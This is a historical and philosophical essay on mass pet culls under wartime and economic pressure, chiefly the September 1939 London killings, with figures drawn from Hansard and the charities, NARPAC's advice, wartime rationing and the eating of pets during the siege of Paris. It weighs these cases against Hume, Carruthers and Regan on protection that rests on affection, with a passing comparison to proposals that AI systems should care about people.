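# Mass pet culls and abandonment under war and economic pressure

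## Protection that depends on affection

In the first week of September 1939, before any bomb had fallen on Britain, Londoners took about 400,000 cats and dogs to vets and animal charities to be killed. In *The Great Cat & Dog Massacre*, the historian Hilda Kean (2025) puts this at around 26% of the city's cats and dogs. The government had not ordered this, and most of the owners had presumably been fond of their animals.

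Pets are among the best-treated animals in the world, mostly because the people they live with feel affection for them. War, hunger, state orders, recessions and rising prices have all strained that affection, sometimes with terrible results for the animals and sometimes with surprisingly little effect. These cases are also relevant to AI, because one proposal for keeping people safe from AI systems far more capable than themselves is that such systems should care about them.

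### Affection, law, usefulness and bargaining power

Affection-based protection is the safety a being has because someone with power over it is fond of it, rather than because it has enforceable claims. A pet spaniel depends largely on this kind of protection. Its family buys its food, pays its vet and decides whether it lives.

The great advantage of legal protection is that it applies even to people who feel nothing for the animal, but it usually doesn't guarantee a pet's life. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence in England and Wales to cause a pet unnecessary suffering, but still allows an owner to have a healthy dog put down humanely.

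An animal's usefulness can protect it for as long as it has a job to do. A farm cat, for example, may be safe because it catches mice, whether or not the farmer likes it. In August 1939, Britain's National Air Raid Precautions Animals Committee (NARPAC), which the Home Office had just helped to found, urged people not to destroy their pets, partly because animals kept down rats and mice in the cities (Kean, 2019, *80 years ago*).

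Bargaining power is harder to find in pets, but Matthew Taylor (2014) argues in *Grounding Animal Rights in Mutual Advantage Contractarianism* that some have it. He sets three conditions. The animal must be able to adjust its behaviour to how people treat it, it must be able to make those who treat it badly worse off, and their loss must exceed what they gain from the bad treatment. Withholding a benefit counts as causing a loss, so a cat that refuses to let a rough owner stroke it has some leverage. This seems right, but the leverage works only on an owner who is fond of the cat and wants its company, so it is weakest once the owner has decided to do without the cat.

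Most animals have some mixture of these protections, but it helps to separate them because they fail for different reasons. Affection, unlike usefulness, can itself lead an owner to kill an animal. An owner who expects bombs or starvation may kill a pet because he loves it and wants to spare it the suffering.

### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

David Hume described this sort of dependence in general terms in *Of Justice*, section three of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By justice he meant chiefly the rules of property and promising. In his view it exists only because it is useful, and he tested this idea by imagining different conditions of life. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to divide it up. If every person cared as much for others as for himself, promises would be pointless, because people would already want to help each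 other. Hume thought families come close to this. In a shipwreck or a starving city, the ordinary rules lapse and people seize what they need to live.

Hume then imagined a rational species living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. The "laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain them. The creatures would keep their possessions only by permission, and human "compassion and kindness" would be the only check on what people did to them. Hume added that people are plainly in this position towards animals.

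Hume's imagined creatures have reason, but it does them no good because they lack power. He still holds that people have a real duty to use them gently. It is unclear how well that duty would hold under pressure, because the text gives conflicting evidence. In the passage on famine and siege, people whose rules of justice have lapsed may still use only such means as "humanity" permits, so kindness appears to outlast justice in an emergency. Yet straight after the remark about animals, Hume observes that Europeans, believing themselves far superior to American Indians, threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" towards them. Their sense of superiority was enough to cause this without a famine, and once their kindness had gone, nothing else protected the American Indians.

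### Carruthers: duties about animals, owed to people

The philosopher Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He defends a form of contractarianism, the view that moral duties come from an agreement among parties who can bargain and keep terms. In his version, which he calls contractualism, the parties are rational agents, who can govern their conduct by general rules and think about what would follow if everybody adopted them. He argues that animals cannot do this and so have no rights. People can still have indirect duties, which concern an animal but are owed to another person.

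In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Carruthers looks for the basis of such duties in several places. The chapter *Contractualism and Animals* begins with property. A neighbour who kills your dog wrongs you, much as he would by setting fire to your car. But this gives the dog no claim against you, its owner, and Carruthers accepts that, as far as property goes, an owner may destroy a dog as freely as a car. He then considers the distress of people who love animals, and compares it with public fondness for a fine old building. That fondness may oblige the owner to leave the building alone, but the obligation gives way if it is his only home and he must alter it to live there. The obligation also covers only what other people cannot help seeing.

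Carruthers does not think people's feelings about animals can fully explain why it is wrong to hurt them. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good with a cat. Out of boredom, she ties the cat to the wall and throws darts at it. Nobody else will ever find out, so nobody else can be upset by it, but it still seems very wrong.

Carruthers gives his settled answer in a later chapter, *Contractualism and Character*, where he argues that the act is wrong because of what it reveals about Astrid. Cruelty to a cat shows an indifference to suffering that might also extend to people, and rational agents would agree to cultivate the opposite disposition. This gives a pet some protection from its own owner, even in private, but not much. Carruthers holds that sympathy over a death is sympathy with the plans it cuts short. Animals have no such plans, so a person who is unmoved by an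 animal's painless death need not be cruel. Almost any serious motive, such as earning a living, also excuses causing an animal pain. Pets are somewhat better protected than other animals because Western owners treat them as "honorary humans", which he regards as a local custom, and cruelty to them is therefore stronger evidence of bad character.

The obvious difficulty is that human infants are not rational agents either. In a later essay, also titled *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers replies that people are so deeply attached to their children and aged relatives that they would fight any state that treated them as disposable, so an agreement that left infants without rights could never keep the peace. He says attachment to pets is rarely so deep and may not be universal, and that an owner would be unreasonable to take up arms when the state orders a dangerous dog put down. He adds that rational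 parties might even arrange society so that people did not form attachments that interfere with right decisions. Part of this argument is a factual claim about how much people will do for a pet, and wars and evacuations provide evidence about that.

### Regan's objection

Tom Regan (1985) attacked contractarian theories in *The Case for Animal Rights*. In a simple version, he pointed out, neither a small child nor a dog can sign the contract, so both depend on the "sentimental interests" of somebody who can. This protects dogs, whales and baby seals fairly well, but the duties weaken, perhaps to nothing, for farm animals and laboratory rats, because few people have any feelings about them.

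Regan thought that contract theory fails even for humans. A bare contract does not guarantee everyone a part in drawing it up, so a group with the power to enforce its terms could leave the rest out. Under such a contract, apartheid would not have been wrong if few white South Africans minded it. John Rawls had improved on this by having the parties choose rules without knowing their own race, sex or talents. Regan argued that Rawls's version still leaves out young children and others who have no sense of justice, although anyone who tortures a child surely wrongs the child. He concluded that anyone who tortures an animal must wrong the animal too.

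Regan instead ascribed equal "inherent value" to every creature that is the subject of a life, with a welfare that matters to it, whether others love or hate it. He did not think kindness could take the place of this principle, because a generous racist is sincerely kind to members of his own race, and that kindness is part of the injustice.

Carruthers has a partial answer. His argument about infants turns a widespread attachment into a rule, so an orphan whom nobody loves has the same rights as a cherished child. The orphan is therefore much more secure than a pet, whose life depends on the feelings of one household. But the rule still depends on how much people care and whether they would fight, which was Regan's original objection. Regan's view avoids this problem by appealing to inherent value, which explains why killing a healthy dog is wrong, but this moral claim does not by itself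 protect the dog.

### What each view leads one to expect

All three are theories of what people owe, so they predict behavior only if people act roughly as the theory allows. Suppose first that owners stop caring about their pets. On Hume's account, only the owner's feeling protected the animal, so it should lose that protection, apart from whatever general humanity remains. Carruthers's account suggests that owners who no longer want a pet will have it killed painlessly or pass it on, and that few will torture it or leave it to starve. Regan holds that the wrong is just as great as before, but his description of the contract suggests that the losses will fall on the animals that the fewest people care about.

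Carruthers makes his most definite prediction about owners who still care about their pets but have something more important at stake. If attachment to pets is shallow compared with attachment to relatives, and any serious human purpose may override it, we would expect owners to give up their animals under fairly modest hardship and to comply when the state tells them to. Owners who go hungry to feed a dog, or refuse rescue without it, are evidence against his factual claim about attachment, though not necessarily against his moral view. Hume's remarks on famine suggest a higher threshold, at which people also break the rules that govern how they treat each other. Regan offers no threshold, since on his view hardship does not cancel the animal's claim.

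### Four outcomes, and how to count them

Press reports and charity appeals often lump together killing, abandonment, relinquishment and falling adoptions, which mean quite different things. Only killing is irreversible, and it may come from affection, as in mercy killing, as well as from a lack of it. Abandonment means leaving a pet, in an empty flat or by a road, without handing it to anyone. Relinquishment means handing a pet over to a shelter, which an owner may do despite being very attached to it, for instance because a new landlord will not accept dogs. When adoptions fall, no owner has given up a pet. Shelters fill because fewer people are taking animals in, but headlines about full shelters then read as if the public were discarding its pets.

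One outcome can also replace another. If full shelters turn owners away, recorded relinquishments fall, but some of those animals are abandoned on the street or euthanized by a vet instead. A fall in one series is therefore weak evidence of anything unless the others are checked too.

A count of pets killed or abandoned needs a baseline before it can help show that owners' affection weakened, because owners also give up and put down animals in ordinary years, and the numbers vary by season. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals reported that the number of cats and dogs people brought to its London clinics for destruction had doubled when war began, which is more informative than a total alone.

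A count is also hard to interpret without the total number of pets, because it can rise while the rate stays the same. If a town's dog population grows from 10,000 to 13,000 in a year, and the number of dogs given up annually rises from 200 to 260, the count has risen by 30% but the rate is still 2%. The London figure is informative largely because it comes with a share, about a quarter of the animals, which no plausible growth in pet-keeping could explain.

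Finally, the change must have a cause other than how people collect the numbers. Shelter intake, the number of animals entering shelters in a period, includes both strays and relinquished pets, and if a shelter changes how it records the two, either count can surge. If fifty more shelters join a national database in a year, its intake figure rises even if no more owners give up their dogs.

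## Britain, 1939 to 1945: a mass killing, then years of care

### From Munich to the first week of war

During the Munich crisis of September 1938, a year before the mass killing, Germany's threat to Czechoslovakia nearly brought Britain into war. Expecting gas attacks, some people fled London and others rushed their pets to the animal charities. Owners pictured their animals going mad at the sound of the sirens and running through streets full of mustard gas, according to Number One London's *England's War Time Pet Crisis* (2017), a popular account. Kean writes that the RSPCA, Battersea Dogs' Home and Our Dumb Friends' League killed some of these animals, while the National Canine Defence League refused to. Most of the owners agreed to wait and see what happened, according to the historian Maggie Andrews (2017) in a review of Kean's book, and the crisis passed.

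Britain declared war on Sunday 3 September 1939. The first air-raid warning sounded the same day, and although it was a false alarm, people expected the bombing to start at once. Families sent their children to the country, returned their library books and shut up their houses. Many found new homes for their rabbits, birds, cats and dogs. Others queued outside vets' and charities' clinics, and at one small shelter in north London the queue stretched for half a mile. Colin Dickey (2017), in *The Pets' War*, calls the killing that followed "a calm and orderly massacre". But some owners queued that month for advice. A picture in the illustrated weekly The Sphere, *Women queuing with their dogs for RSPCA advice, Sept 1939* (1939), shows owners waiting to ask how to keep their dogs safe.

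The charities could not keep up. The police asked the RSPCA to keep its clinics open round the clock. The National Canine Defence League used up its chloroform, as Kean notes, and began electrocuting dogs instead. The People's Dispensary for Sick Animals (PDSA), a charity well known in East London, could not burn the bodies fast enough, partly because the blackout ruled out fires at night. It buried many in a meadow at Ilford.

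Colonel Robert Stordy, the chief of NARPAC, described another burial, on reclaimed land in the East End. In an interview printed in New Zealand as the Northern Advocate's *Million British Pets Die* (1940), he said that he had watched 80,000 pets being buried in one night, and that the sight upset even vets who had served in war. In a second version, the Timaru Herald's *One Million Pets Destroyed* (1940), he listed Alsatians, Scotties and other dogs with first-class pedigrees among the dead. These were expensive animals, so the killing went well beyond strays and unwanted litters.

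London Zoo killed its poisonous snakes in case a bomb let them out. Some keepers had spent 25 years with reptiles and wept openly, according to Time's early 1940 article *Great Britain Animal Raid Precautions*.

In the same week, newspapers wrote about Baerchen, a chow that Joachim von Ribbentrop and his staff had left behind at the German embassy. On 7 September the *Daily Mirror* cited his treatment as proof that the Nazis were brutal even to pets. That day's *Times* reported that the animal charities' premises were full of bodies and that people were bringing in thousands more animals every day. The British public evidently still cared about dogs, and numerous readers offered a home to Baerchen, whose name and story they knew.

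No bombs fell that September. Kean dates the first on Britain to April 1940, and the sustained bombing of London began in September 1940, a year after the queues. Food was not yet scarce either. The owners were responding to anticipated pressure, hardship they expected but had not yet met. Kean points out that the London total is more than six times the number of civilians killed by enemy bombs in the whole country during the entire war.

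### How many animals

Nobody appears to have kept a full count of the pets killed, and published figures run from 400,000 to nearly a million. The lowest figure, which covers only London, appears in the RSPCA's post-war book about animals in the war and in Brigadier Clabby's official history of the Royal Army Veterinary Corps. Kean says the press gave much the same number in 1939. Clabby could have taken his figure from the RSPCA, so these may not be independent estimates. Sir Robert Gower, a politician and the RSPCA's president, put the number at nearly 750,000. Time reported over 500,000 for Britain as a whole, and the Timaru Herald quoted unnamed experts who thought it was nearly a million.

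Gower's figure and the London figure are compatible if Gower meant the whole country. The other numbers don't fit some later writers' claims that 750,000 pets were killed in London alone, or that these deaths were a quarter of all the pets in England. If 400,000 was 26% of London's cats and dogs, the city had about 1.5 million of them, and 750,000 would be half. The *Veterinary Record*, the profession's journal, had estimated two million in Greater London, which would make 400,000 one in five. According to Atlas Obscura, NARPAC estimated that England had six or seven million dogs and cats, so 750,000 would be about one in nine.

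Dog licences provide a check independent of the charities. Hansard (1941), the official record of Parliament, gives 3,021,580 licences for England, Wales and Scotland in 1938–39 and 2,801,025 in 1939–40, a fall of about 220,000, or 7%. One post office in central London told the Timaru Herald's correspondent that it had sold 25% fewer, which is close to the share of London's pets that the RSPCA's figure implies. But this is only one post office, and some of its customers had probably left London with their dogs.

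If half the animals killed were dogs, the London figure implies 200,000 dead dogs, nearly the whole national fall in licences. Gower's figure implies 375,000 and the figure of a million implies 500,000, both well above that fall. The higher totals are still possible if most of the victims were cats, if many of the dogs had no licence, or if people soon got new dogs. The licence figures also depend on when in the year owners renewed. But they fit better with a few hundred thousand deaths, concentrated in London, than with a million across the country.

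The RSPCA's report that killings at its London clinics had doubled is harder to reconcile with a London total of 400,000. In 1937 the society put down nearly 105,000 cats and dogs, more than half of them at its headquarters and the rest at its branches, or about 2,000 a week. Twice that is 4,000, one per cent of the London total. Other charities and private vets would have had to kill the remaining 396,000 within days. The RSPCA also said that its staff worked "day and night" that week, which seems more work than 4,000 animals would have required across a dozen or so clinics.

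The most likely explanation is that the society was comparing longer periods. If its killings for the whole year doubled, and most of the extra ones came in early September, it would have killed roughly 100,000 animals in the rush, a quarter of the London total. This is a guess, and the total of 400,000 may also be too high. Stordy's figure of 80,000 in one night, if correct, makes a total in the hundreds of thousands believable, but he did not say how anyone had counted them. The surviving records do not settle the question. When Kean first asked the RSPCA's archive about the killings, it replied by email that it held no evidence of any massacre, although the society's own magazine had described them in October 1939.

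The 1937 figures also show how ordinary it was to have a pet killed. Besides the RSPCA's 105,000 animals, owners brought nearly 6,000 cats and dogs to Battersea and its branch at Bow to be killed that year. The two homes also killed about 18,000 strays, many of them presumably dumped by their owners. Several other charities offered the service cheaply. Some of these animals were old or very sick, and the totals do not separate them from the healthy ones. Andrews adds that people routinely drowned unwanted puppies and kittens. Londoners who took healthy cats to a clinic in September 1939 were therefore doing something familiar, at a place that already existed for the purpose, but more people were doing it at once.

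### What officials advised

*Bonzo's War* (2013), by Clare Campbell with Christy Campbell, puts much of the blame on the government. BBC News' *The little-told story of the massive WWII pet cull*, an article about the book, opens with the claim that a government pamphlet led to the killing. In a passage that Truthdig reproduced, Christy Campbell says that people "were basically told to kill their pets and they did". Kean disagrees. She points out that the government never ordered the killing, and the publisher's summary of her book, *The Great Cat and Dog Massacre*, adds that the government, vets and charities all advised against it.

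Both sides can cite a real text. The Campbells are referring to *Advice to Animal Owners*, a pamphlet that NARPAC produced in 1939. *The National Air Raid Precautions for Animals Committee*, an article by RCVS Knowledge, the charity of the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, quotes the pamphlet. NARPAC suggested sending animals to the country, much as parents were sending their children. If owners could not place their animals with neighbours, it advised, "it really is kindest to have them destroyed". Many national newspapers also printed the advice. Dickey's statement that NARPAC never advocated the destruction of pets is therefore too generous to the committee.

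The other text is the NARPAC statement that Kean quotes, beginning "Those who are staying at home should not have their animals destroyed." The two do not strictly conflict, since the first is for people who are leaving and have nobody to take the animal, and the second is for people who are staying. But an anxious owner who read only the first could easily conclude that the authorities thought killing a pet was a kindness.

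The order in which the texts appeared matters, and historians disagree about it. Kean places the second text in August 1939, which would make it a warning that a great many owners ignored. RCVS Knowledge places it after the killing, in a booklet called *Wartime Aids for All Animal Owners*, and attributes the booklet to an intervention by Herbert Morrison. In this account, Morrison became Minister for Home Security in October 1939 and asked NARPAC for measures to reassure the public and stop the slaughter. But Morrison did not take office until October 1940, and in Hansard (1940) Sir John Anderson is still answering questions about NARPAC as Home Secretary in August 1940.

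Morrison cannot have started the scheme either. *Protecting Pets*, a newspaper report sent from London on 14 October 1939, describes the registration discs and street-by-street animal guards that RCVS Knowledge credits to him, and presents both as new. The booklet explains the same arrangements, so it probably dates from that autumn or later. In the booklet at least, the sentence about staying at home therefore looks more like a correction than a warning. Kean may be referring to an earlier printing of the same words.

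A Home Office booklet from the same year, *Air Raid Precautions for Animals* (Handbook No. 12; Home Office, 1939), may have added to the impression that officials expected animals to be killed. One page, *Cash captive bolt pistol for animal destruction* (The National Archives, 1939), shows a device that drives a steel bolt into an animal's skull. RCVS Knowledge describes a Home Office publication that prominently advertised such a pistol as "the standard instrument for the humane destruction of domestic animals". Domestic animals included horses and cattle, for which vets and slaughtermen commonly used these pistols, so the page is poor evidence that the Home Office wanted people to shoot their pets.

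NARPAC was only partly official, so attributing all this to "the government" is also an overstatement. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1941), the Lord Privy Seal set up the committee in the summer of 1939, but most of its members represented the animal charities and the vets, who promised to pay for its work in the towns. The Treasury contributed £1,000 and later advanced £1,500 for equipment. Kean writes that many vets resented having so little say in the preparations and published their own literature arguing that it was their job to talk owners out of killing their pets.

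In Hansard (1950), Sir Thomas Moore asks a minister planning civil defence to remember the chaos at the start of the last war, which he blames on a lack of foresight in issuing instructions. Another member hopes to avoid a repeat of the "indiscriminate slaughter of household pets". Neither suggests that the government had told people to kill their pets.

The pamphlet cannot have been the main cause of the killing, because owners had besieged the same charities during the Munich crisis, before NARPAC existed, but it may well have persuaded some undecided owners in 1939. Advice clearly had some effect at the clinics. Staff at Battersea and Bow urged owners to take their animals home, and Battersea killed fewer animals than the other charities, though some of the owners it turned away may simply have gone elsewhere. Most owners had agreed to wait in 1938, which suggests that many would have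 done so again if more people had asked them to.

### Why owners did it

Contemporaries gave mostly practical reasons. According to the Northern Advocate, owners feared that evacuation, the call-up and food rationing would make it impossible to look after their pets properly. A single man about to join the army, or a mother leaving London with three children to lodge in a stranger's house, had a real problem however fond they were of the dog.

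The state had done little to help pet owners. Dickey, following Kean's book, reports that NARPAC gave instructions and assistance for moving horses and other useful animals to the country but made no public provision for pets. Public shelters did not admit them. Kean does not hold the state directly responsible, but she argues that its inaction made it easier for owners to part with their animals. The Duchess of Hamilton ran a scheme that evacuated dogs and cats to her estate at Ferne in Wiltshire, and many owners gave their animals to friends. But one country house could have taken only a tiny share of 400,000 animals, and friends who were also leaving London could not help. The lack of plans is a good explanation for why owners who had to leave had their pets killed, but it does not explain why owners who stayed at home, and could have kept their pets there, did the same. No one recorded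 how many owners were in each group.

Mercy is a plausible motive for both groups. One man had his cat Lulu put down because he could not take him out of London and hated the idea of Lulu "in other hands" or in danger from the war. In her review of Kean's book, the historian Juliet Gardiner mentions owners who knew how much the bangs and flashes of Bonfire Night frightened their pets. These owners killed partly out of fondness. They wrongly expected bombs within days, and most of them probably underestimated how well a cat or dog would cope when the bombs did come.

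Some parents talked about their children in the same way. Mass-Observation, a research project that collected diaries and interviews from ordinary people, recorded a housewife who had been gathering poisons "with guile and cunning" and had enough for herself, her husband and all the children. She remembered the last war and did not want any of them to live through another. "I shan't tell them, I shall just do it," she said. A father of 45 said he would rather see his two boys dead, and would poison them if he thought it was coming. Dickey, who reports these remarks, says many others echoed them that summer.

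No mass killing of children followed. Dickey argues that many people redirected the impulse to kill their children towards their pets, whose deaths could satisfy the wish to be merciful without destroying society. But there is no evidence that the people who talked of poisoning their children also killed their cats, and a handful of interviews cannot show how common the thought was. People also talk to interviewers about doing things they would never do.

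There are simpler reasons why the children were safe. The government had organised trains to take them out of London, so their parents had a better way to protect them. Killing a child was also murder, whereas killing a cat was legal and cheap, and a charity would do it. Carruthers's claim that people are much more attached to their children than to their pets is surely true, but it cannot be the whole answer, because if love and fear had been enough to produce mercy killing, the children would have been in more danger than the cats.

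Writers often call the episode a panic, and people were very frightened and wrong about what was coming. But the word doesn't fit if it means that they acted without thinking, because everyone in a half-mile queue had an hour or more to reconsider, and some did. Andrews tells of a boy who saw a ginger cat waiting its turn outside a vet's and insisted that his mother rescue it. The cat lived with the family throughout the bombing.

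Kean suggested that the killing was one of the jobs that marked the start of the war: "evacuate the children, put up the blackout curtains, kill the cat". This is the best explanation of the timing. The danger of bombing was no greater on 5 September than in the weeks that followed, yet the great majority of the deaths came in the first few days, when people were getting their households ready and watching their neighbours do the same. The explanation is difficult to test, since few people would say they had killed a dog because they wanted something to do, and it doesn't explain why killing pets was one of the jobs in the first place.

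The First World War probably explains part of this. Londoners remembered stray cats and starving dogs in the streets, and how people who went short had resented well-fed pets. In 1915 *The Times* had declared that with every penny needed for the Empire it was no time "to maunder over cats". The next year it ran pictures of the Lambeth Cat Show and observed that several of the cats were fat. Andrews mentions wartime suggestions for stewing pet guinea pigs with mushrooms. By 1939 many adults had grown up with the idea that a pet was a luxury to give up in a war, and that a pet that wasn't killed quickly would die slowly in the streets.

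The luxury explanation does not fit the dates. If owners had given up their animals mainly because pets ate food that people needed, the killing should have grown as food became scarce. But the largest wave of deaths came in September 1939, when nothing was rationed. Some owners may have used thrift as a respectable excuse. *The Times* thought so by November, when it complained that people were still having dogs destroyed "for no better reason than that it is inconvenient to keep them alive".

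The reasons must have varied between households, and no one can now say what share of the deaths each accounts for. Practical difficulties and the wish to spare the animal are the best supported, because people gave these reasons at the time. Memories of the First World War made the fears vivid, and the declaration of war led people to act on them in the same week. Usually only one person in a household made the decision. As a child, the art critic Brian Sewell loved his dog but had no say when it was killed at the seaside. Decades later he wrote of the "cold, hard, vengeful aversion" the killing had left in him.

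Regret set in quickly. "There was no need for any of them to go," Stordy said in April 1940, adding that his committee had 500 vets working for free. He was promoting the committee, but others had already made the same complaint. In October 1939 a vet wrote to the *Eastern Daily Press* that it was ghastly for people to sacrifice their pets without reason, and in November the broadcaster Christopher Stone told his BBC audience that to destroy a faithful friend needlessly was a way of "letting the war creep into your home". The loss of so many cats also had practical effects. *Time* reported a plague of rats and mice, and said a rector in Suffolk had to play his radio at full volume to drown out the gnawing.

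### Discs, shelters and the dogs of Dunkirk

About three-quarters of London's cats and dogs survived the first week. From October 1939 NARPAC set out to register them, along with horses, farm animals and a few monkeys. Each animal received a numbered disc for its collar, so that a finder could return it to its owner after a raid. Volunteers called National Animal Guards went door to door with the discs and a collecting tin. They wore white armbands, and each looked after about a hundred households. They could tell people where to find the nearest vet, but NARPAC did not expect them to treat animals. *Pets A.R.P*, a report from that December, describes London divided into districts under volunteer vets, with thousands of first-aid posts in preparation.

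Kean writes that more than three and a half million animals were wearing the discs less than halfway through the war. The figure includes horses and farm animals, so it doesn't show what share of pets were registered, but it is far too large for only a few enthusiasts to have taken part. The London Museum has one guard's book, the *National A.R.P. Animals Committee Registration Book*, in which Mrs E. Reeves listed the cats and dogs that had strayed around Uxbridge.

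Some people who had wavered in 1939 came to depend on the animals they had kept. Nella Last, a housewife in Barrow-in-Furness whose Mass-Observation diary later became famous, had wondered whether to have her dog put down. She went on to write that he was "more than an animal" to her and often read her mind. Other people took in animals for the first time. Women whose husbands were in the forces and whose children were in the countryside got dogs for company. A Mrs Hill in Devon housed an evacuated London child and a Samoyed, and the two comforted each other.

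The army's treatment of dogs in June 1940 was much harsher. British soldiers retreating through France had picked up many strays, and many of the men expected to bring them home from Dunkirk. The military shot some of the dogs in France before the men embarked. Others reached England, where RSPCA inspectors killed a significant number in quarantine pens. The soldiers were fond enough of the dogs to bring them across a collapsing front, but they were under orders and had no say in what the officers or quarantine officials decided.

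Quarantine existed to keep out rabies, and it was also hard on dogs with influential owners. The British ambassador to Germany came home in 1939 with his dog, Hippy, in his arms, and the press emphasised the contrast with Ribbentrop. Hippy spent six miserable months in quarantine kennels and died soon afterwards.

Heavy bombing reached London in September 1940 and prompted another rush of owners to have their pets destroyed, according to the BBC article that Truthdig quotes. Neither source gives a number. Accounts describe this wave only briefly but the first in detail, perhaps because the second was smaller or because newspapers had much else to report by then. The second wave is the most direct evidence that real danger, as well as imagined danger, led people to kill their pets.

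Other owners took risks to stay with their animals. Communal shelters were not supposed to admit pets. *Our Bark-est Hour*, a popular history of wartime pets, describes people who tied their dogs outside, smuggled them past the wardens, or stayed at home rather than leave them. Families with garden shelters could take their dogs in, and the National Canine Defence League built a shelter for dogs in Kensington Gardens. After a raid on 20 September 1940, rescuers found an 80-year-old veteran and his Pekinese dead together in their usual armchair, and in Bexhill a woman died clutching her spaniel. Such stories made the British look brave and kind and were popular with newspapers, so they are a poor guide to how common this devotion was. But owners who stayed above ground during an air raid for the sake of a dog risked their lives, which suggests that they did not see the dog as a luxury.

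### Feeding pets on the ration

Rationing put ordinary owners under less acute but longer-lasting pressure. Civil servants at the ministries of agriculture and food calculated that the country's dogs ate 280,000 tons of food a year and its cats drank 18 million gallons of milk. For the 2.6 million dogs licensed in 1940–41, that is about two-thirds of a pound a day each, and rather less if unlicensed dogs are included. Much of this food was unrationed or was scraps that people would not have eaten. People also gave milk to cats, although the regulations prohibited it.

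Housewives struggling to feed their families also made soup and stew from bones the butcher had supplied for the dog. The charities published recipes to stretch the available food, such as mashed butter beans, or rice cooked in the water from stewed nettles. In the bombed streets of the Isle of Dogs, someone kept a parrot alive in its squashed cage on bacon rind and crusts, and it swore at its rescuers.

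Officials considered making owners keep fewer dogs or feed them less, but gave up each time. One proposal was to restrict the ingredients for dog biscuits. Civil servants concluded that this would be self-defeating because owners would give their dogs human food instead. They assumed that people would rather go a little hungry, or break the rules, than let their dogs starve, and they planned the nation's food supply accordingly. This is stronger evidence of attachment than most of the diaries, because the civil servants had no sentimental reason to make that assumption and would have liked to save the grain.

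Officials also considered taxing dogs more heavily. *Failed attempts to regulate dogs in the Second World War* (Kean, 2015) describes the discussion, drawing on records in the National Archives. A civil servant who had lived in Berlin in the 1930s recommended Berlin's system, with a tax of £5 on a first dog, £6 on a second and £12 on a third. His colleagues replied that the British were less law-abiding than the Germans and would just give the second dog to a neighbour. A senior official thought that a heavy increase would be unpopular and laborious, and would have "achieved no real saving". The minister agreed that the government had to allow for "psychological factors" and doubted that a measure that depressed public morale would help the war effort. Officials also rejected the conscription of dogs, which the Nazis had adopted, and the government was wary of appearing to imitate Nazi methods.

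British dogs had no claims of their own against the ministry, but they had a second layer of protection during these years because their owners could vote and the government needed those owners to stay cheerful and keep working. This bears on Carruthers's argument that attachment to pets is too weak to force the state to give way. Officials did not fear an armed uprising, but they expected widespread evasion and grumbling, and in a country that depended on voluntary effort this was enough to make them leave the dogs alone. Because the protection came from owners' affection, it did not help a dog whose owner had already decided to take it to the clinic to be killed.

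Kean argues that people and their pets grew closer during the war, and Andrews finds her evidence convincing. But the owners most ready to part with their animals had done so in September 1939, so those who still had pets in 1942 would have been a more devoted group even if nobody's feelings had changed. Diaries and interviews also over-represent people who liked to talk about their animals. Nella Last's change of mind and the people who took on new pets in wartime show that some attachments did grow, but not how many.

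The licence figures give a rough idea of the whole population, including households that kept no diary. The number of licences fell by 7% in 1939–40 and by another 6% in 1940–41, the year of the heaviest bombing. Some of the second drop may reflect the second wave of killing, and some may reflect owners who stopped paying. Some must also reflect dogs that died of other causes and were not replaced. By then the total for England, Wales and Scotland was 13% below its pre-war level. In England and Wales alone, the number fell from 2,836,649 in the year to March 1939 to 2,455,258 in the year to March 1943, also a drop of 13% (Hansard, 1943). Nearly all of the decline had therefore happened by the spring of 1941, and two more years of rationing made little further difference to the number of dogs.

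## Paris and Leningrad: pets eaten under siege

British owners killed hundreds of thousands of pets before food was short, and most owners never came near starvation under rationing. In Paris in 1870 and Leningrad in 1941, enemy armies cut off the food supply and people ate cats and dogs. Leningraders were far hungrier than Parisians, so the two sieges give some idea of how hungry people had to be before they ate pets. They also allow a comparison of how well pets and people were protected, since people had to rely on one another's restraint under the same hunger.

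### Paris, 1870 to 1871

Many Parisians were fond of animals before the war. *The Beast in the Boudoir* (Kete, 1994) describes how the family dog became common in middle-class life in nineteenth-century Paris. *Pulling a Rabbit out of a Cat* (Spang, 2009) reports that in 1838 the police caught a gang that butchered cats and sold the meat, and that one newspaper called it a massacre of the innocents.

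The Prussian army surrounded Paris on 19 September 1870 and, as Times Higher Education notes, chose to starve the city rather than attack. The government had used an old census to plan three months of food for 1.5 million people. A count in December found over 2.5 million, according to Breanne Swim's study of food and class during the siege, *La Nourriture qu’ils ont désiréé*. The daily meat ration for an adult fell from 100 grams in mid-October to 30 grams by mid-November.

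Cats and dogs went on open sale at about that time. An American, Robert Sibbet, saw a stall selling them on 12 November and put the price at 20 to 40 cents a pound, less than the 50 cents for a plump rat, according to Atlas Obscura's *During an 1870 Siege, Trapped Parisians Dined on Rat, Cat, and Elephant*. By January a cat or dog cost 25 francs, as Swim found in an unpublished journal. The National Guard, which many working men had joined for the money, paid 1.5 francs a day, so a cat cost nearly 17 days' pay.

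At first, much of the butchering was in the poorer districts, where families could no longer get horsemeat. Then richer people took up the new meats as a novelty and drove prices beyond what the poor could pay. According to Rachel Hope Cleves's *Food & the Siege of Paris* (2013), restaurants served cat stewed with mushrooms and legs of dog garnished with young rats. A butcher at the Saint-Germain market advertised his dog and cat meat with a patriotic slogan about resisting to the last.

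Some diners were still uneasy about eating pets. Henry Labouchère, who reported the siege for a London newspaper, thought kittens excellent with onions. He said that spaniel tasted something like lamb, "but I felt like a cannibal" (quoted in Futility Closet's *an open mind*, 2011). He also described customers at a dog and cat butcher's in the rue Blanche, who checked that nobody they knew was watching before they slipped in (quoted in Mental Floss).

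Most of these diners probably did not eat their own pets. Swim writes that many owners tried to save their animals for as long as possible, and that many let them out to fend for themselves when they could no longer feed them. Anyone who wanted meat could easily catch a cat loose in the street. It is unclear how many animals died this way. Pickwick Archivist's *Gutter Rabbits & Other Parisian Delicacies* (2013) quotes an estimate of over 25,000 cats eaten, but does not say how anyone arrived at it.

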